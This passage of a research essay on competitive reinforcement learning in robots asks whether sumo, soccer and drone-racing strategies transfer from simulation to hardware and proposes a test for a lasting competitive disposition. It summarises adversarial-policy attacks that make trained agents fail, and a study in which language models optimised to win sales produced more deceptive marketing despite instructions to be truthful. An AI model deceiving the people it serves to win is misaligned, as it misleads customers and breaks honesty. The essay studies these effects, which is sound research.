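The researchers began with a motionless dummy as the opponent. They then used the resulting programs as the starting point for fights between two moving robots. In other experiments, they changed the scoring during the run or used opponents they had designed. At first they rewarded approaching the opponent, pushing it and staying in the ring. This produced robots that moved extremely slowly, so they added rewards for speed and for exploring the ring. They also gave a bonus for pushing the opponent out, with a larger bonus for a faster win.

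The robots in these experiments learned to shove on hardware, so the results cannot show whether a shove learned in simulation works on a real robot. The experiments also rewarded pushing directly. Sharabi and Sipper describe earlier work by Liu and Zhang that is closer to a transfer test. Liu and Zhang evolved pushing programs in simulation and ran the best of each generation on a physical robot, but the opponent was a stationary dummy that could be heavy or awkwardly shaped but did not push back.

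Suitable legged robots are now easier to find. *MQE* (2024) includes a sumo game for simulated four-legged robots and a contest in which two of them try to push each other off a bridge. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a physical version of the ant, with learning experiments designed to give results within an hour. Researchers could build two of these, train a policy on an accurate simulated copy, and count how often each robot leaves a real ring.

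### Why a shove is harder to simulate than a punch

Real legged robots can already push objects. In *Learning Multi-Agent Loco-Manipulation for Long-Horizon Quadrupedal Pushing* (2024), two Unitree Go1 robots worked together to push a box and a T-shaped block to a target. The policies that chose where to go and how to push came from simulation, while the robots' built-in controller handled the walking. In *iGPC* (2026), a real G1 kept pushing a box for ten seconds and then let go, which shows that a learned controller can sustain long contact on hardware.

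An opponent is a more difficult object, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose two 30 kg humanoids stand still and push against each other at a height h of 0.8 metres. Each feels the same horizontal force F. A robot's feet slip if

F > μ m g

and it tips over backwards if

F > m g x / h

where μ is the friction between its feet and the floor, m is its mass, g is gravity, and x is how far its centre of mass is in front of its heels. With μ = 0.6, the feet slip at about 177 newtons. With x = 20 cm, the robot tips at about 74 newtons, so it would tip first.

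If one robot's centre of mass is 1 cm farther back than the simulator assumes, its limit drops by about 4 newtons and it tips before an otherwise identical opponent. A 5 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.5 starts to slide at about 25 newtons, well below the robot's limit, so the robot could still push it even if the simulator underestimated the box's friction by half. A contest between evenly matched robots has no such margin, so a small modelling error can change the winner.

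A punch is more forgiving of simulation errors because it is short. The opponent's balance depends mostly on the total impulse. A punch of 2 newton-seconds changes the speed of a 30 kg robot by about 7 cm per second, whether the contact lasts 5 milliseconds at 400 newtons or 20 milliseconds at 100. The simulator can therefore model the hardness of the contact quite inaccurately and still predict roughly the right disturbance. RoboStriker's simulator calculates the physics every 5 milliseconds, so a very short impact may last only one step, and its peak force is not very reliable. This is a bigger problem for a reward based on force than for staying upright.

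A shove lasts long enough for simulation errors to build up. If a real foot slides slightly more than a simulated one, the robot leans differently, its opponent reacts, and the force changes again. The robots may also touch at the hands, arms and chest at once. A model of perfectly rigid bodies often cannot determine how the force divides among several contacts, just as it cannot determine how much weight rests on each leg of a four-legged table. The simulator therefore uses one of many possible divisions, while the division on real robots depends on how much the joints and covers bend. The motors must also sustain high torque throughout the shove, when a falling battery voltage or a slow response matters most.

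*Solving the Real Robot Challenge using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports similar trouble with policies that learned in simulation to move a cube with a robot's arms. The real cube seemed to slide more freely than the simulated one, and the policies often had difficulty getting control of it. Sometimes an arm got stuck pressing the cube against the wall. As a makeshift solution, the researchers had the robot make seven random movements whenever the cube had failed to reach its target position for 50 steps. Their best policy still won that phase of the competition. A humanoid locked against an opponent could not safely free itself this way, because a few random movements might make it fall.

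## Motor skill or adversarial strategy?

When a real robot lands a punch, the movement has transferred to hardware, but the robot may not have timed it in response to its opponent. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the opponent and keep everything else the same. They can move the opponent, remove it, replace it with an unfamiliar one, or leave it in place and stop rewarding the robot for beating it.

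### Moving the opponent on the soccer pitch

Haarnoja and colleagues ran a test of this kind in simulation. In an eight-second set piece, the opponent stood still with the ball. In all ten trials, the agent first walked to the line between the ball and its own goal, where it could block a shot, before turning towards the ball. In ten control trials, the opponent stood away from the ball, and the agent went straight to the ball every time. If the opponent's position made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 90,000 experiments.

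The agent probably learned this in matches. Conceding a goal carried a 1000-point penalty in the full game but none in the earlier stage, when it was learning to score. Guarding its goal had no benefit until it faced opponents that could shoot.

The opponent in the set piece never shoots, so the detour only delays the agent. The policy responds to where the opponent is, whether or not the opponent is a threat.

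On the real robot, Haarnoja and colleagues ran a different set piece, with a motionless opponent halfway between the robot and the ball, which were three metres apart. The robot walked around the opponent in all ten trials and scored in nine. In 14 control trials, with the opponent off to one side, the robot walked straight to the ball and scored 13 times.

This is good evidence that a response to an opponent's position can transfer to hardware, but the response may be collision avoidance rather than strategy. The robot would have to walk around a chair too, and it had already learned from the interference penalty to keep clear of opponents. The test in simulation is better evidence of strategy, because avoiding a collision does not require standing between the ball and the goal.

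Repeating the simulated test on the real pitch would take less than three minutes of playing time. The researchers could leave the opponent out, because the robot gets the opponent's position from the motion-capture system. They could send it a false position and see whether it defends against a robot that isn't there. In real matches, they saw robots repeatedly place themselves between an attacker and the goal, but did not count how often.

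In another set piece, the agent took an average of 30 short steps to reach the ball when the opponent had it, compared with 20 longer strides when the opponent was elsewhere. Human defenders also shorten their steps so that they can change direction quickly. Haarnoja and colleagues are unsure whether the agent does it for that reason, and suggest that it may just be staying on the line between the ball and the goal. A curved path is also longer than a straight one, which could explain some of the extra steps. They do not say whether they ran this test in simulation or on a real robot.

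### Value maps

A further piece of evidence comes from the critic, a network used in training to predict how much reward the agent will go on to collect. Haarnoja and colleagues gave the critic made-up situations and mapped its predictions:

- With the ball at the agent's feet, the predicted reward was high if the ball was moving towards the goal or staying within the agent's control.
- It was much lower if the opponent stood between the ball and the goal the agent was attacking.
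- With the opponent far from the ball, the best places for the agent were those from which it could shoot. There was also an area of low predicted reward around the opponent, which the researchers attribute to the interference penalty.
- With the opponent near the ball, the best places formed ridges where the agent would block a shot.

The last two maps help to separate strategy from collision avoidance. A penalty for walking into the opponent explains why the critic rates the area around the opponent poorly, but not why it rates positions between the ball and the goal highest. The maps therefore support the view that the agent's detour in simulation was defensive. They are weaker evidence than the set pieces because the policy controls the robot and can fail to do what the critic rates highly.

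### Drones after a rival's crash

Pasumarti and colleagues compared, apparently in simulation, how their sparse competitive drone-racing policy flew the complex track against an active rival and after the rival had crashed. Without an active rival, the policy's top speed fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second, and it passed the final gate at 5.4 metres per second instead of 8.3.

The drone slowed down when it had no active rival, which a drone that had learned only to fly fast would have no reason to do. Without an active rival, it gains little reward by flying fast and can still lose points by crashing. The policy does not observe the reward, so it must be responding to the rival's position and velocity. Pasumarti and colleagues do not report how many races these speeds come from.

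They also recorded a blocking manoeuvre between two real drones. The leader, only slightly ahead, flew wide as it entered a gate and forced the other drone to the outside, where it hit the gate's frame. In another real flight, against a crashed rival, the policy took a safer line. The reward has no term for flying wide or getting in the way, and the policy had no further training after simulation. If the leader flew wide because the rival was close behind, a strategy learned in simulated competition worked on hardware.

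It is hard to tell from a single recording whether the drone flew wide to block its opponent. A drone can also fly wide because it entered the turn too fast or because the simulator underestimated drag, and the result would look the same on video. One block also doesn't show how often the policy blocks. A three-lap race includes 18 gate passages. Even if the researchers had picked the race at random, one block in 18 passages would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 27%. If they chose the clip because it contained a block, it can't be used to estimate the rate.

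Researchers could test for blocking by recording the leader's path through the same gate in many races and comparing the path's width when the rival is half a metre behind, far behind or out of the race. The leader is blocking if its path widens only when a rival is close enough to overtake.

### Unfamiliar opponents

A strategy that depends on the opponent can also fail when the opponent changes. Bansal and colleagues found that after very long training, their agents did well against some types of opponent but poorly against others, such as agents trained from a different random seed. In its summary of the project, OpenAI describes the policies as precisely tailored to specific opponents. Win rates during training also rose and fell as each side adapted to the other.

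To address this, they trained three policies together. In each match, the program picked one of the three at random as the opponent, using either its current version or an older one. For comparison, they trained three more policies separately, each through ordinary self-play. They then played the policy with the highest recent training reward from each group against the other, averaging the results of 800 games at each point in training. The jointly trained humanoid was clearly better. For the ants, the two methods performed about equally, perhaps because ants from different runs behaved too similarly for variety to help.

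The two finalists had never faced each other, so neither could have learned the other's habits. But the humanoid that trained in a group may have won through better tactics or just through better balance, since it had practised against a wider range of shoves. Testing both in the simulated wind would help distinguish these explanations. If they stayed up equally long, better balance would be a less likely reason for the win.

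Self-play is still prone to overfitting to one opponent and to forgetting how to beat older ones, according to *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper recommends choosing harder opponents more often, as Hogg and colleagues did in their game of tag. Overfitting also occurs outside robotics. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), a language model practised a bargaining game against itself under a strictly competitive objective. It reached valid agreements more often in self-play, but what it learned worked poorly against another model, GPT-4.

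An opponent that transfers badly to real hardware can behave in unfamiliar ways. For example, the sparse competitive drone crashed three times against the dense competitive one, twice while it had a clear lead and once when both drones were rushing for the central gate at the start. Pasumarti and colleagues blame the rival's behaviour, which was unlike anything in their policy's training.

A rival that is well behind should not affect a drone that only has to fly the course. The crashes suggest that the policy's responses to its rival can make it fly worse, even when it could win by ignoring the rival. But the track is a figure of eight, and each lap goes through the central gate twice, so a leader can still meet a slower drone there. To rule out a physical obstruction, the researchers could fly the leader alone while sending it the rival's recorded positions. If it still crashed, the cause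 would be its observations of the rival.

### Opponents trained to exploit a policy

Research on making these agents lose separates skill from strategy most clearly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents, called adversaries, against frozen copies of the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. The adversaries were rewarded only for winning and trained for less than 3% as long as the agents they faced.

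In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the adversary's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. They did not change the runner's network or body. The table shows how often the runner won.

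| What the runner observes | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's actual position | 53% | 14% |
| A fixed position | 22% | 99% |

The runner could get to the line almost every time if nothing stood in its way (bottom right figure), so it had a motor skill that did not depend on observing the opponent. In a normal game (left column), its win rate fell by 31 percentage points when it could not observe the opponent, which is good evidence that it had also learned a strategy that depended on the opponent. Against the adversary, the same responses to the opponent lowered its win rate by 85 points.

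To cause this, the adversary had to find particular positions that made the runner respond badly. Unfamiliar behaviour was not enough. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, though they won 30 to 50% in the penalty game.

In sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary could not lie down and instead learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three sumo humanoids fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversaries trained against the other two won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did, so the weakness varied a lot between training runs. The scoring also affected the results, because Gleave and colleagues counted a fall as a loss even if nobody had touched the player, whereas Bansal and colleagues had counted it as a draw.

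Adversaries did much worse against ants than against humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an opponent with more joints can present more unusual combinations of positions. By this reasoning, the real robots might be less vulnerable, because the soccer robot receives only four numbers about its opponent and the racing drone six. But the drone's crashes against an odd rival are a reason for caution.

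Further training against an adversary protected the runner only partly. That adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Mixing both opponents in training reduced the forgetting. After either kind of training, Gleave and colleagues could train a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. The new adversary won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the extra training seems to have removed the original confusion.

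Later work has made such attacks harder but has not eliminated them. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained agents against a varied population of opponents in two fairly simple games. Attackers needed more training to beat these agents, and larger populations gave better protection. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), defenders in the board game Go trained against one adversary after another. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one still won 81% of games against it.

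Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, report an attack that succeeds more often than the original in the humanoid games. The size of the improvement is uncertain because, in their experiments, the original method won 51% of games in You Shall Not Pass, far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues had reported. All of these attacks took place in simulation.

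### When winning no longer matters

None of the tests so far can show that the agents have a competitive disposition, because beating the opponent was always rewarded. The kneeling sumo player was close to a harmless bystander, but the humanoid that tried to tackle it was still in a sumo match, where winning earned a reward.

Two predictions are plausible for how a robot trained in competition would act around another robot when there is nothing to win. One is that it would mistake the other robot for an opponent and obstruct it. Its policy has inputs for an opponent's position, and in training those inputs only ever held the position of an actual opponent. The soccer agent guarded its goal against a robot that never shot, so a harmless robot may well trigger the same responses as a dangerous one.

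The other view is that competitive behaviour depends on details that a new task would change. The racing drone flew more cautiously once its rival had crashed, without further training. A robot may have no learned response to seeing a bystander walk away from it. If the robot keeps learning, shoving takes time away from the new task, so the habit should fade.

### A test for a competitive disposition

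To decide between these views, one needs robots with the same body, network and amount of training that differ only in whether they learned to compete. Comparing a sumo robot with one that trained alone would not be enough, because the solo robot would be meeting another robot for the first time. At least three kinds of training are needed:

| Training | Another robot in the arena | Reward for beating it |
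|---|---|---|
| Sumo | Yes | Yes |
| Separate errands in a shared arena | Yes | No |
| Alone, with random pushes | No | No |

The most important comparison is between the first two rows. Robots in the shared arena would have met and bumped into others, but never gained from getting in their way. The third row shows how a robot behaves if it has learned to cope with pushes but has learned nothing about other robots.

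The neutral task could again be walking to a mark. A sumo policy has no input for a mark, so all three groups would need one from the start and would have to practise walking to marks, with no other robot present, between their other training episodes. The test would then combine a mark to reach and a nearby robot, both already familiar, for the first time. The tested robot would be rewarded only for reaching its mark. The bystander would walk to its own mark along a path that did not cross the tested robot's.

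Three measurements would cover the behaviours in question:

- Contact: the total impulse on the bystander, which captures both hard blows and long shoves.
- Obstruction: how much longer the bystander takes to reach its mark than when it is alone.
- Approach: how directly the robot moves towards the bystander when it is within a metre. The cosine in the soccer robots' interference penalty would work here, used as a measurement and not as part of the reward.

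A clumsy robot might bump into others without responding to them. To allow for this, the experimenter could run each test twice, once normally and once with the bystander hidden from the policy, as Gleave and colleagues did with the adversary. The effect of competitive training is then

D = (S_seen − S_hidden) − (E_seen − E_hidden)

where S is the sumo group's score on one of the measurements and E is the score of the group that ran separate errands. Suppose sumo robots hit the bystander in 30% of trials when they can observe it and 10% when they cannot, while the errand robots hit it in 4% and 10%. Then D is 20 − (−6), or 26 percentage points. The sumo robots would be seeking contact and the errand robots avoiding it, even though both groups were equally clumsy.

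The experimenter would need several independently trained robots of each kind, because different training runs can produce quite different behaviour. Thousands of trials with one robot from each group would not be enough. With five robots per group, if the type of training had no effect, every sumo robot would score higher than every errand robot in only about one in 252 experiments.

Two variations would help to explain a positive result. In the first, the bystander sometimes faces the robot and comes closer, like a sumo opponent, and sometimes walks away. If the robot shoves it only when it approaches, the robot is probably mistaking it for an opponent. In the second, the robot is trained with an extra input that has one value for sumo and another for walking to a mark. If the robot still goes out of its way to shove the bystander when the input indicates walking, that would be much stronger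 evidence of a disposition.

The last stage would be further training on the neutral task, with the bystander present and contact neither rewarded nor punished. If competition left only a habit, D should soon fall to zero.

### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have run this test with a physical or simulated robot. The closest studies compare agents trained under different rewards, without transferring them to a neutral task.

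*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes agents that learned to play the video game Pong under competitive and cooperative rewards. Competitive agents were rewarded when the ball got past the other player, and they learned to put the ball back into play quickly. Different rewards produced different styles of play, but each style came from a separate training run, so the study does not show whether a competitive agent would keep its style in a cooperative game.

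*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) is closer because its agents could attack each other. In one version, they learned to avoid hurting each other, and killings almost disappeared by the end of training. They still used the attack action often when nobody was in range, but almost stopped using it when an opponent was close enough to hit. In another version, with no clear incentive to compete, agents did not seek each other out but nearly always attacked an opponent within range.

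If agents can end up attacking others without a clear reason to compete, as in that last result, then a sumo robot's attacks in the disposition test do not by themselves show that sumo caused them. *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (2025) gives another reason to include a comparison group. Its two agents learned to navigate around each other, yet they behaved like the hawks and doves of game theory, where hawks stand their ground and doves give way. A robot that refuses to make room may have learned to do so by sharing a space, without any contest.

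Researchers have run a similar test with language models, but for cooperation. *You Only Align Once* (2026) took a model trained only on a game called Red-Black and tested it, without further training, in a simulated economy where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. One population had 100 copies of the trained model and another had 100 copies of the original, all given the same prompt encouraging them to exploit others. The trained population succeeded in 91.5% of its trades and the original population in 21.6%.

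This is good evidence that a social tendency learned in one game can persist in another, at least in a language model, but it is only weak evidence about robots. A language model can describe both games in the same words and may recognize that cooperation applies to each, whereas a sumo policy receives joint angles and distances.

There is also evidence that competition can make language models behave worse. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. But the models were still competing for approval when El and Zou measured the deception. It may have helped them win, so it is closer to a strategy than a disposition.

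### Weighing the two predictions

The argument for a lasting disposition usually starts with people. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, suggests that competition between humans plausibly drove the development of traits like deception, manipulation and a desire for power. By analogy, agents that learn among rivals might acquire similar motives. This is a reason to run the test, but it is weak evidence about what a sumo robot would do, because the robot has learned only one game with one way to win, while people compete over many kinds of things throughout their lives.

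A frozen policy seems quite likely to obstruct a bystander that looks and moves like an opponent. This would matter to anyone standing near the robot, whatever the cause, but it would not show that the robot had acquired a general tendency to act against others, since the same policy might not respond to a bystander that was farther away or facing another direction.

The habit seems more likely to fade after further training. The runner that trained against an adversary soon lost its ability to beat a normal blocker, so strategies for a particular opponent can disappear quickly when training stops rewarding them. However, that runner had to learn a conflicting response. If shoving a bystander delays a robot by only a second or two, training might discourage the habit too weakly to remove it.

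The controller's design also matters. In a layered system like that of Rho and colleagues, a disposition would probably be in the high-level policy, the only part that observes other robots.

Designers can also discourage obstruction during the competition itself. *Multi-agent safety*, another essay, proposes adding a penalty for undesirable behaviour to the reward that drives agents to compete, but notes that in an open-ended simulated world it may be unclear which behaviour is undesirable. This is much easier to decide in one-against-one soccer, where the interference penalty is a working example. It would be worth testing the soccer robots on a neutral task too, and comparing them with robots trained without the penalty, to find out whether they still keep their distance from others outside a match.
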